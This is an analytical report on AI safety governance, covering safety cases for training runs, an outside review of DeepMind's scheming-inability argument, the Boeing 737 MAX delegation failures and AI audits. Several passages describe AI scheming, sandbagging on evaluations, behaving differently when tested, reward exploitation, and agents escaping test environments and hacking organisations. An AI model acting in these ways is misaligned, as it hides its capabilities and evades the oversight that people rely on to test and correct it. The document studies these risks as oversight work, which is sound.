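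Requiring the document before a run continues would still mean that the people who want to continue have to show that the run is safe enough, rather than a worried employee having to show that it is dangerous. Others could then examine their reasons. The benefit depends on somebody having the authority to reject a bad argument, and the company regards the document as an aspiration, not yet as a firm condition for going ahead.

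### The argument for extending trust in steps

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and behaviour the company wants its models to have. It argues for this gradual approach more fully than OpenAI's procedures do. Because training is imprecise, a model may end up with mistaken values, possibly without the model or its developers noticing. The constitution therefore asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct AI. Claude may object, and may refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not resist through deception or sabotage.

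Anthropic accepts that this will sometimes make a model with good values hold back from an action that would have been right. It does so because people cannot yet verify models' motives well enough to know which ones could safely be left unrestrained. The company expects to let AI systems do more on their own as trust grows. It treats giving them power that nobody could take back as a much more serious step, to be avoided for now where possible.

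A simple calculation shows the structure of the argument. Let p be the chance that a model has seriously bad values, H the harm such a model would do with more authority, and C the benefit lost by withholding that authority from a good model. Withholding it is better on average when

pH > (1 − p)C.

If H is 100 times C, this holds whenever p is above 1/101, or about 1 per cent. Nobody can currently show that p is lower, because tests only sample a model's behaviour.

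Developers can justify extending authority by reducing either p or H. Good behaviour in one stage is evidence for a lower p. Spending caps, isolation and a working halt system reduce H by limiting what a bad model could do before someone stopped it. The calculation therefore favours small, reversible steps. Good behaviour under tight limits does not justify removing them all at once, because H may rise much faster than p falls.

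The gradual approach still exposes people to a capable system that nobody has proved safe, and Tegmark and Omohundro would object to that. Its advantage is that it can be used with today's models, for which no such proof exists.

### The company as its own judge

The argument for small steps assumes that whoever decides when to take the next one will judge the evidence fairly. OpenAI profits from its releases, and it also designs the tests, interprets the results and decides whether they are good enough.

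On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine the company's safety work from inside. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

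Even generous access would not give the assessors power to stop anything. Outside rules might, and in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. A bill described by Ted Lieu's office would go further and let the US Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in a "loss-of-control scenario". For now, apart from voluntary commitments such as the White House Accord, much of the outside pressure comes after something has gone wrong. EconoTimes reports that California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped from testing environments, and is asking a court to order safeguards.

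Competition can influence whoever judges a release, even when everyone involved is sincere. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said in April 2025 that it would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Its earlier policy was to release nothing above "medium" risk. These categories are not directly comparable with Astra's 2026 rating, which describes what the model can do before safeguards reduce the danger. But the 2025 change made a rival's release a possible reason for accepting more risk, even though that release does not make OpenAI's model safer.

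The events of 2026 also count against the most cynical view. OpenAI paused valuable training twice, delayed a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and accepted high monitoring costs. Both pauses were short, though, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Anthropic maintained that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. According to TechSpot, it has since admitted that its agents also escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations.

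People who can revise a limit can also relax it. OpenAI is rewriting its framework again, with good reason, since much of the document dates from 2023, when many of the risks were hypothetical. A company that could never revise its rules would be stuck with its early mistakes. One safeguard is to make limits harder to loosen than to tighten. For example, any senior safety employee might be able to tighten a limit immediately, while loosening it would require published reasons and the consent of someone outside the company. OpenAI's board committee could fill part of the outsider's role, but it belongs to the same organisation.

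### A reviewable limit for the whole industry

A company that slows down alone may lose ground to its rivals. In September, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with other developers, and that agreement might be hard to reach. On 30 November, Altman and fellow co-founder Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would move as people became more capable and more confident in AI safety. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards in place.

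This would be a reviewable limit like Acme's $25,000 threshold, applied to a whole industry. It could reduce competitive pressure, since a developer that stopped at a limit would know its rivals had to stop there too. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that an agreement would still have to settle who reviews the evidence and who can require a pause. The first check would test how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal sets neither the first threshold nor the standard for passing.

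If the developers decide these things together, they may all want to relax the limit at the same time, which would be a common-cause failure. Antitrust law is also an obstacle, because Altman and the head of Anthropic have already helped to prompt a lawsuit by publicly supporting a slowdown.

For the yardstick, OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next word. If the N words that actually follow had probabilities p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is

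(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

Suppose a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Better prediction gives a lower number, so an agreed limit would be a score that no developer could go below without passing the safety check. Measuring perplexity takes little compute, and OpenAI has published how its scores have changed.

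On 4 December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate. However, he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. The first and third points are connected because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software or carrying out long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A developer close to the perplexity limit could therefore keep increasing its model's abilities through reinforcement learning without ever reaching the limit.

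That side effect would be particularly bad because reinforcement learning is the kind of training OpenAI had to pause in August, and it can teach models to exploit flaws in how their work is scored. OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other tests, which partly answers the criticism. Those tests would have to measure the abilities that reinforcement learning adds, and developers would have to agree on them before a model that passed the perplexity test became too capable to monitor.

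## Outside review of a safety argument: DeepMind's scheming inability case

OpenAI treats safety cases for its training runs as an aspiration, but Google DeepMind has published one in outline. In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at the company argued in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* that current models were almost certainly unable to do severe harm by scheming (pursuing hidden aims while evading oversight). Almost a year later, an outside team published a detailed attempt to find fault with the argument.

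### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

A safety case is a tree with a main claim at the top, such as "Acme's agent is safe enough to pay existing suppliers". Smaller claims support it, such as "Jane catches forged invoices". The bottom level is evidence, such as a test in which Jane caught 19 of 20 planted forgeries. The levels are connected by arguments for why the evidence supports a claim, or why several small claims together establish a larger one.

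A defeater is safety engineers' term for a reason to doubt any part of the tree. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, explain that it can cast doubt on a claim, the evidence, or the link between them. A forgery that got past Jane last week counts against the claim. If a colleague warned her about the test, the evidence is poor. If Acme has since tripled the number of invoices she checks, the result may be genuine but a poor guide to how well she checks them now.

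In a formal proof, every step follows with certainty from earlier ones, and a program such as Rocq's kernel can check it. The evidence in a safety case makes claims likely but not certain, and people have to judge whether each step is good enough. But a safety case can cover matters that nobody knows how to formalise, such as Jane's attentiveness.

Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes a method that brings safety cases closer to proofs. Wherever possible, the smaller claims should logically imply the larger one, which often means adding an unstated assumption. For example, dealing with fraud, typing errors and duplicate invoices makes payments safe only if nothing else can go wrong, so the case must include that claim too, with evidence for it. This gives critics a specific claim to challenge. The method also requires a systematic search for defeaters, and the developer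 must answer each one or consciously accept the remaining risk.

Bloomfield and Rushby also ask whether the evidence would have looked different if the claim were false. One measure they describe compares the probability of evidence e when claim c is true with its probability when c is false:

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)].

Suppose a careful Jane would catch at least 19 of the 20 forgeries with probability 0.9, and a careless Jane with probability 0.1. The measure is then 0.8/1.0, or 0.8, which is strong support for her being careful. If a colleague had warned her, even a careless Jane might catch that many with probability 0.9. The measure would then be zero, and the same score would be no evidence that she was careful.

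Small doubts about the parts of a safety argument quickly add up to a larger doubt about its conclusion. Barrett, Fox and colleagues studied a fragment of a safety case about cyber attacks, in which one claim depended on seven parts. If the parts are independent and each is true with probability p, all seven are true with probability p⁷, so a developer would need about 99.3 per cent confidence in each part to be 95 per cent confident in the claim. Of the 19 practitioners interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), however, 13 had a negative view of putting numbers on confidence and only one had a positive view. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves recommend the numbers mainly for comparing versions of an argument and finding its weakest parts.

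### What DeepMind argued

DeepMind's main claim is that an AI model in a given deployment "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", meaning even if its aims differed from those its developers intended. This claim is attractive because it does not depend on the model's aims, which nobody can yet verify.

Phuong and colleagues argued that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm. The first is stealth, the ability to get around oversight unnoticed, at the level of the most skilled humans. The second is at least basic situational awareness, the ability to work out facts about oneself and one's surroundings and to use them. They also argued that the model lacked at least one of these abilities. If both premises are true, the main claim follows.

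DeepMind's researchers based the premise about what a scheming model would need on published research and their own analysis of how a model might sabotage code, research or people's decisions. To support the premise about what models can do, they ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, using simulated tasks in which a model could succeed by acting covertly or by discovering and using facts about its own set-up. None of the leading models they tested showed a worrying level of either ability. DeepMind published the tests and the results. The tests measure what models can do but not what they are inclined to do, a limit that the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) points out.

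A safety argument based on a model's inability stops holding once models improve enough. DeepMind expected this one to hold for immediate successors within four months. Meanwhile, its engineers were trying to make models better at planning and at understanding people, which makes a product more useful but could also make a model stealthier. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro passed 3 of 11 situational-awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges, which DeepMind judged to be still below its critical level.

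### Four person-months with the published paper

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe the review in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months. The team came from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, City St George's, University of London, and SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. Some members had never worked on a safety case. Another, Robin Bloomfield, helped create Assurance 2.0, so the review is not a neutral test of that method.

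The reviewers worked from published documents. DeepMind clarified the main claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end. It did not give the reviewers its internal risk analyses, if it had any, or details of how it oversees its models.

Each reviewer first read the paper alone and wrote down doubts, so that nobody's first impression would influence the others. Two of them then each took one branch of the argument, examined every step and criticised the other's work. The team also wrote its own description of the system, worked out how the system could do severe harm, and judged how strongly the test results supported the claims. Finally, it wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against a safety case. A counter-case only has to show that the developer has not justified the conclusion, not that harm will happen.

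The reviewers' experience seems to have mattered at least as much as their method. They report that many of their concerns had already emerged in the first reading, especially from members with more experience of AI and safety engineering. The two who weighed the evidence with probabilities in mind found that this forced them to think carefully, but that the outputs were "not directly useful".

### How the argument fell short

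Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, describe three main ways an assurance effort can fail. It can address the wrong risks, use techniques too weak for the risks it addresses, or fail to communicate its claims. The reviewers found all three kinds of problem in DeepMind's case.

The communication problems began with the main claim. Read literally, it covers any severe harm from a misaligned model, but the argument covers only scheming. Phuong and colleagues did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own threshold: a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. "Internal deployment" might mean use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, who maintain products that billions of people use. It was also unclear whether the "model" included the tools, memory and software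 around it. This matters because, as Bloomfield and Rushby argue, assurance should concern the deployed system and its application, not just the AI model.

The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or meant it only as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which may have been unfair. In its November report, DeepMind said that research on these tests was too new for it to set explicit risk acceptance criteria based on them. But it had also cited the case in the document describing Gemini 2.5 Pro, where a reader could easily have taken it as a justification for deployment.

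The reviewers identified routes to severe harm that don't require stealth or situational awareness. An employee might give an agent far more access than its task needs, or staff might rely on AI so heavily that they no longer understand their own systems. A scheming model might also need less situational awareness than DeepMind assumed, because its instructions could already contain facts it would otherwise have to discover.

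Engineers in older industries also find it hard to identify the right risks. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify that a system met its requirements. They trace all the system failures in such accidents to the requirements themselves or to the analysis behind them. They therefore criticise both company safety frameworks and Guaranteed Safe AI, whose world model, specification and verifier cover only three of the eight steps in their account of safety engineering. The missing steps include identifying hazards and checking that the safety requirements deal with them all.

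The tests were also weaker evidence than their number suggested. Nine of the eleven awareness tests measured essentially the same thing, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. Those nine checked whether a model notices that its own settings prevent it from finishing a task and changes them. Only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support. For both abilities, the reviewers judged the results to be moderate evidence that the model did badly on these tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the ability in real use.

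A more basic problem is that a model might sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but did not rule it out. If a model that hides its stealth ability would fail the tests as often as a model without that ability, the measure of support is zero, as it was when Jane knew about the test. Sandbagging is also a potential common-cause failure, because a model that concealed its abilities could fail both sets of tests. This would undermine the safety margin that DeepMind's argument appears to gain from needing only one of the two abilities to be missing.

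It seems unlikely that Gemini 2.5 Pro hid its abilities, since doing so consistently would take much of the skill being tested. This reassurance weakens as models improve. Models also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In a later study, *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, this suspicion sometimes made them act more safely, but it sometimes made them act less safely because they concluded that they were being tested on deception and should pass.

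### Following one claim through the review

DeepMind argues that a harmful model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans. This argument depends on the claim that "[h]umans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm." If ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled saboteurs, and a company watches its AI at least as closely as its employees, an AI saboteur would need exceptional stealth too.

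The reviewers started with the evidence, which DeepMind's diagram of the argument labelled "threat modelling and examples". They found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph asserting that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company. They concluded that this was an intuitive analogy, not an established fact.

They then looked for counter-examples. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and, on one estimate, cost the UK alone at least $2 billion. In August 2012 faulty software at Knight Capital, a trading firm, sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases people had access to powerful systems and the ordinary controls failed, without anyone needing to hide anything.

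These examples are less decisive than the reviewers suggest. Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, and both disasters were accidents, whereas DeepMind's argument concerns deliberate harm. The examples do suggest that a saboteur could submit a damaging change that looks like an honest mistake, which might take little stealth.

The reviewers also mention the French bank Société Générale, which fits the claim better. In 2008 it lost €4.9 billion after a junior trader hid unauthorised bets behind fictitious trades. The trader had learned how the bank's controls worked in an earlier job there, and deliberately evaded oversight.

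Even if the claim about humans were true, it would apply to AI only if companies oversaw AI at least as well as they oversee people. DeepMind itself lists reasons to doubt this. AI agents act faster than people and can produce more work than anyone can review, and companies have a financial incentive to check it less. In one of DeepMind's tests, models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56 per cent of the time without being detected.

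This weakness affects the claims higher up the tree. If a model could do severe harm with less stealth than the best humans, its failure to match them does not show that it is harmless. DeepMind could repair the argument by describing its oversight precisely, measuring how often human reviewers catch bad changes, and setting the stealth threshold accordingly. It could also limit the claim to places where that oversight applies. Otherwise the case would have to depend on the model's lack of situational awareness, for which the evidence is also weak.

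### Why reviewers should try to show the system unsafe

The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, an approach they took from Nancy Leveson. It is meant to counter the bias of people who write a safety case for their own product. They know what conclusion they want, and may unknowingly choose tests that are unlikely to reveal a dangerous ability.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues compare the arrangement to a trial, in which the defence lawyer and the prosecutor are biased in opposite directions. They cite a missile-defence system in which outside reviewers discovered a risk of inadvertent launch. Someone involved attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers' different mindset, since they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

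One objection is that a determined critic can always find another doubt, so no system would ever pass. Assurance 2.0 allows for this by letting a developer accept a remaining doubt after assessing the risk. Someone must then decide which risks are acceptable, and the comparison with a trial fails here because DeepMind itself decides whether its argument is good enough, with no judge independent of both sides.

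The reviewers' complaint about sandbagging shows why a judge would be useful. One of the gaps they list is that the case does not prove the model was not sandbagging. Nobody can currently prove this for a large language model, so strictly requiring proof would block every release that relied on tests like these. That might be justified for systems that can do severe harm, but it depends on how much risk to tolerate, which reviewers cannot settle by finding flaws in an argument.

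### What outsiders added and what they could not do

The reviewers' appendix lists 20 defeaters, or reasons to doubt the safety case, of which DeepMind had already published ten. DeepMind deserves credit for this self-criticism, and the review would have been impossible without it. But DeepMind kept its conclusion without estimating the risk from those doubts or explaining why that risk was acceptable. The reviewers insisted that a developer do both before relying on the case.

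Insiders could easily overlook some of the ten new defeaters. For example, DeepMind had mainly tested the model on its own, although the software around it can supply information, store details from earlier sessions and combine harmless-looking steps into a harmful sequence. DeepMind had also assumed that human oversight works, without evidence of how tired or hurried reviewers perform.

The reviewers could not determine how well DeepMind's oversight works. They spent part of their three months reconstructing things DeepMind may already have had, such as a description of the system and an analysis of how it could cause harm. They write that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents. METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage risk reports, which they call the closest comparable work, involved more engagement with the developer. The reviewers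 also did not rerun DeepMind's published tests, so they examined what the results meant but did not check whether they were right.

The reviewers recommend that developers state precisely what decision the case supports, which version of the system it covers, where that system will run, the known hazards, and what would make the case invalid. Where possible, reviewers should run tests themselves, read the model's logs and observe how monitors behave in practice. A company may have good reason to keep some evidence secret, but it should state that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers. The reviewers also want the case to list the company as its author, not individual employees, partly because people find it uncomfortable to criticise colleagues or to receive criticism.

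The reviewers advise other review teams to analyse the risks themselves before reading the developer's analysis, so that they don't inherit its blind spots. They also advise examining the developer's organisation, because good test results don't show that managers will resist commercial pressure or that the model in use is the one the company tested. Doing this properly requires much more access than this team had, and belongs in the wider audits that some laws now require.

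More access would still not have given the reviewers power over a release. Their paper is dated 27 April 2026, long after Gemini 2.5 Pro came out and after the four months for which DeepMind expected its argument to hold. Ten days earlier, Google DeepMind had issued a new version of its safety rules, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which gives stealth and situational awareness a more formal role and a new capability level. A model that reaches none of the framework's capability levels now counts as an acceptable risk, so the strength of the tests matters more than it did in 2025. If a model reaches the new level, DeepMind assesses the remaining risk itself, and it requires a safety case only at the higher, critical levels. It promises to involve outsiders "where required or appropriate", so the company decides whether to ask them unless a law requires it.

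## When reviewers depend on the company they review: the Boeing 737 MAX

DeepMind's outside reviewers could criticise its safety argument but, unlike aviation regulators, could not stop a release. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new airliner design. It certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017, after Boeing's own employees had done much of the reviewing on the FAA's behalf. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

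The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Staff of the Democratic majority wrote it, and their judgements are harsh. But they worked from internal Boeing documents, and other official reviews support the main facts.

### A software fix for larger engines

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more efficient Airbus. It put larger engines on the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. Because the 737 sits low to the ground, Boeing had to mount the engines further forward and higher up. In some steep manoeuvres, the new position tended to push the nose up, and pilots felt the control column slacken where FAA rules require a smooth response.

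Boeing dealt with this through software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too large, MCAS automatically moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The MAX has two sensors that measure this angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

As first designed, MCAS worked only at high speed, in conditions airliners rarely meet, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing let MCAS act at lower speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also do this repeatedly. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, describes the redesign as a change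 from a "relatively benign" system to a "much more aggressive" one. Boeing had built a safer version for a military tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser once per activation and let pilots override it by pulling back on the controls.

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX flew to Jakarta with a badly calibrated sensor, and MCAS kept pushing the aircraft's nose down. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser's motor, and they landed safely. The captain's log entry did not mention the cut-off switches. The next morning a new crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft hit the sea after 13 minutes, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX began giving false readings just after take-off. MCAS activated four times,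 and the aircraft crashed after six minutes, killing 157.

### The four-second assumption

Boeing relied on the pilots as the backup. It assumed that an unwanted MCAS activation would look to them like a runaway stabiliser, a familiar fault in which the tail motor runs by itself, and that they would respond within about four seconds. Boeing therefore rated the failure as less than catastrophic. A catastrophic rating would have called for a second sensor, because under FAA guidance no single component's failure should be able to cause a catastrophe.

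Boeing had evidence from the start that pilots might not respond as quickly as it assumed. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". An engineer then asked colleagues whether they should assume that some pilots would not recognise the problem quickly enough. Boeing repeated the test result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House Committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA, and no rule required Boeing to do so.

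Real crews also had a harder task than the test pilots. A faulty sensor set off several other warnings at once, including false ones about speed and altitude, and Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond to the combination. Most pilots did not know that MCAS existed. In March 2016, a few hours after Boeing's managers approved the stronger version, a Boeing pilot asked the FAA to let the company leave MCAS out of the flight manual, saying it operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the House Committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew.

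### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

In delegated certification, a regulator authorises a manufacturer's employees to check on its behalf that a design meets the rules. Boeing paid these employees, whom the FAA called authorised representatives, but they were supposed to represent the FAA. The FAA meant to delegate familiar, low-risk work and keep anything new or critical to safety. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

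The FAA initially kept the authority to approve two safety assessments that covered MCAS. It delegated approval of one to Boeing's representatives in December 2016 and of the other in January 2017, although Boeing still had to correct errors in the second. The FAA certified the aircraft two months later.

Dividing the work by risk is sensible, but the FAA depended on Boeing to identify the risky parts. In 2013, a group of Boeing employees noted that emphasising MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training. They planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called speed trim, and an authorised representative agreed. Boeing replies that it repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and called it new. The House Committee accepts that Boeing did not hide the system's existence, but the details went to separate groups within the FAA,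 and nobody there put them together.

Representatives had reason to be cautious about objecting. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Meanwhile, Boeing gave the MAX's chief engineer shares for keeping the programme on schedule.

### What each layer knew

On paper, MCAS had to get past at least five groups before it reached an airline.

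| Layer | What it knew | What it missed or did not pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's engineers | The 10-second test result; questions from colleagues about the single sensor and repeated activation | In June 2016 they decided that no redesign was needed for these problems |
| Boeing's chief engineer for the MAX | That MCAS was becoming stronger, since he approved the change | That it used one sensor, could activate repeatedly and had produced the 10-second result |
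| Authorised representatives | At least four received documents containing the test result, and one had asked about the single sensor | The House Committee found no evidence that they told the FAA |
| FAA | That MCAS existed; some staff observed the stronger version in flight tests | The test result; several certification documents still described the weaker version |
| Foreign regulators | That MCAS existed and, according to Boeing, that its range had grown | How Boeing's own tests had gone; they relied heavily on the FAA's work |

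In December 2015, three years before the first crash, a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor, which was its central flaw. The engineer was also an authorised representative, with authority to act for the FAA. But the question stayed inside Boeing, where colleagues reasoned that pilots could handle a false activation.

### What a proof would have established

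MCAS largely did what its designers had specified. The specification was roughly that the software should move the stabiliser to lower the nose when the chosen sensor reported too steep an angle, the flaps were up and the autopilot was off. On both flights the sensor reported too steep an angle, and the software lowered the nose. If Boeing had formally verified MCAS against that specification, the proof would have been valid and both aircraft would still have crashed.

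However, Boeing also had broader requirements, including that MCAS "shall not interfere with dive recovery", and MCAS violated them on both flights. Proving that it met this requirement would have required a world model of the aircraft, the sensor and the pilots. If the model had assumed a reliable sensor and pilots who reacted within four seconds, the proof might well have succeeded. If it had allowed for false readings and slow reactions, as Dalrymple and colleagues' advice to treat human behaviour as nondeterministic would suggest, the proof would have failed and exposed the danger. Formal methods could therefore have helped, but only if somebody had first questioned the assumptions about the sensor and the pilots.

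Verification might have caught a different fault. The MAX was supposed to warn pilots when its two angle sensors disagreed, but the software tied this alert to an optional display, so it did not work on more than 80 per cent of the aircraft. This violated the specification. Boeing missed the fault in a test in 2015 and discovered it in 2017, then decided, with an authorised representative's consent, to wait until 2020 to repair it. A working alert might have led mechanics to Lion Air's faulty sensor before the fatal flight. Even if a proof attempt had revealed the fault earlier, it could not have made Boeing treat the repair as urgent.

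The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. After the first crash, a draft FAA review identified gaps in what Boeing had told the agency about MCAS but no "noncompliances". The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that as aircraft become more complex, complying with every rule does not necessarily make them safe, because the rules will not cover every situation.

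### Why the layers failed together

The four-second assumption was a common-cause failure, so extra reviewers who shared it could add little protection. The FAA also assumed in its guidance that pilots would deal with a runaway stabiliser in that time, and the international panel found no studies to support the agency's guidance on reaction times. An FAA engineer with no ties to Boeing, working from the same guidance and Boeing's documents, could have approved MCAS too.

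Better information would probably have made more difference than another approval. The international panel believed that if FAA specialists had fully understood MCAS, they would have required a separate paper on its unusual use of the stabiliser. That paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the control surface pilots use to raise the nose. According to Insurance Journal (2019), the FAA had too few specialists on the project to work this out on its own.

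Taking the work away from Boeing's employees would not have removed the company's influence either. FAA managers sometimes overruled their own engineers and sided with Boeing, for example over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. Reviewers can depend on a company for information or goodwill as well as for their salaries, so rules on the independence of AI auditors have to address all three.

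Foreign regulators were most useful when they stopped relying on the FAA's judgement. After the second crash, China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did.

### The case for delegation

Defenders of delegation argue that no regulator could do all this work itself. An airliner contains thousands of specialised systems, and the people who understand them best usually work for the manufacturer. Regulators around the world delegate for this reason, and the FAA has done so for more than 50 years. If it stopped, it would have to hire many engineers away from the industry or make manufacturers wait much longer for approval.

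They can also point to a strong safety record. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines had one passenger death in about 90 million flights. The Joint Authorities Technical Review puts the worldwide five-year average at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. Even after studying the MAX, the panel asked for better communication within the delegation system and did not recommend ending it.

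Flying has been very safe under delegation, but the record doesn't show that delegation made it so. Pilot training, air traffic control and decades of accident investigation contributed too, and many of the aircraft in service had won approval before the FAA expanded delegation between 2005 and 2009. The House Committee thinks the good record did some harm by making Boeing and the FAA complacent. The expertise of company engineers is still a strong reason to let them do the calculations and tests, but it is a much weaker reason to let the company decide which assumptions need outside scrutiny.

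### The 2020 reforms and what followed

Congress made a similar distinction in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, passed in December 2020. The law kept delegation, but for critical design features, the FAA must now check the assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates a safety assessment. Manufacturers must disclose systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA also approves new company representatives individually, and the law bans interference with their work.

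The FAA had cleared the MAX to fly again a month earlier, after a 20-month grounding, with a version of MCAS that compares both sensors. The Senate Commerce Committee found that even during that review, Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure. The original assumption about reaction times had failed, and the tests were supposed to provide independent evidence about it.

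In February 2021, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General reported that it was still unclear whether the FAA could identify future high-risk problems in Boeing's delegated work. The office made 14 recommendations, and the FAA accepted all of them. The FAA was also still short of engineers, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021).

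In February 2024, an expert panel created by the 2020 law found that Boeing had made retaliation against its representatives harder by reorganising how they were managed, but could still retaliate through decisions about pay and lay-offs. As long as the manufacturer employs the reviewers, a ban on interference can reduce this pressure but probably not eliminate it.

A month before the review panel reported, the plug filling an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, killing nobody. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug and put it back without its four retaining bolts. This was a manufacturing error, so it is weak evidence about the new rules for reviewing designs. But inspection had again depended on the company's own information. Boeing had no record of the removal, so no paperwork prompted an inspector to check the bolts. In 2025, US accident investigators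 blamed Boeing's training and supervision, and named the FAA's ineffective oversight as a contributing factor.

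## Audits of AI companies by law and by agreement

Boeing employed the people who checked its designs for the FAA. An outside auditor works for a separate firm, but the company under audit usually still chooses and pays that firm and holds most of the evidence. Illinois will require annual outside audits of AI developers from 2028, and six large AI companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026.

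### What auditors would examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) is a detailed proposal for third-party auditors who would use non-public information to verify developers' claims about safety and security. "Frontier" AI means general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Several of the 48 authors work for organisations that already test or certify AI, such as METR and UL Solutions, and that could gain work if audits became common.

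The proposal covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or users' data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. For each, auditors would check the developer's claims and then compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

The auditors would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware, its information security, how its managers make safety decisions, and AI that only its employees use. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case examined one published argument. The Hugging Face attack supports the wider scope, since an audit of only OpenAI's products would have missed the unreleased research model behind most of the attack.

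### Four levels of assurance

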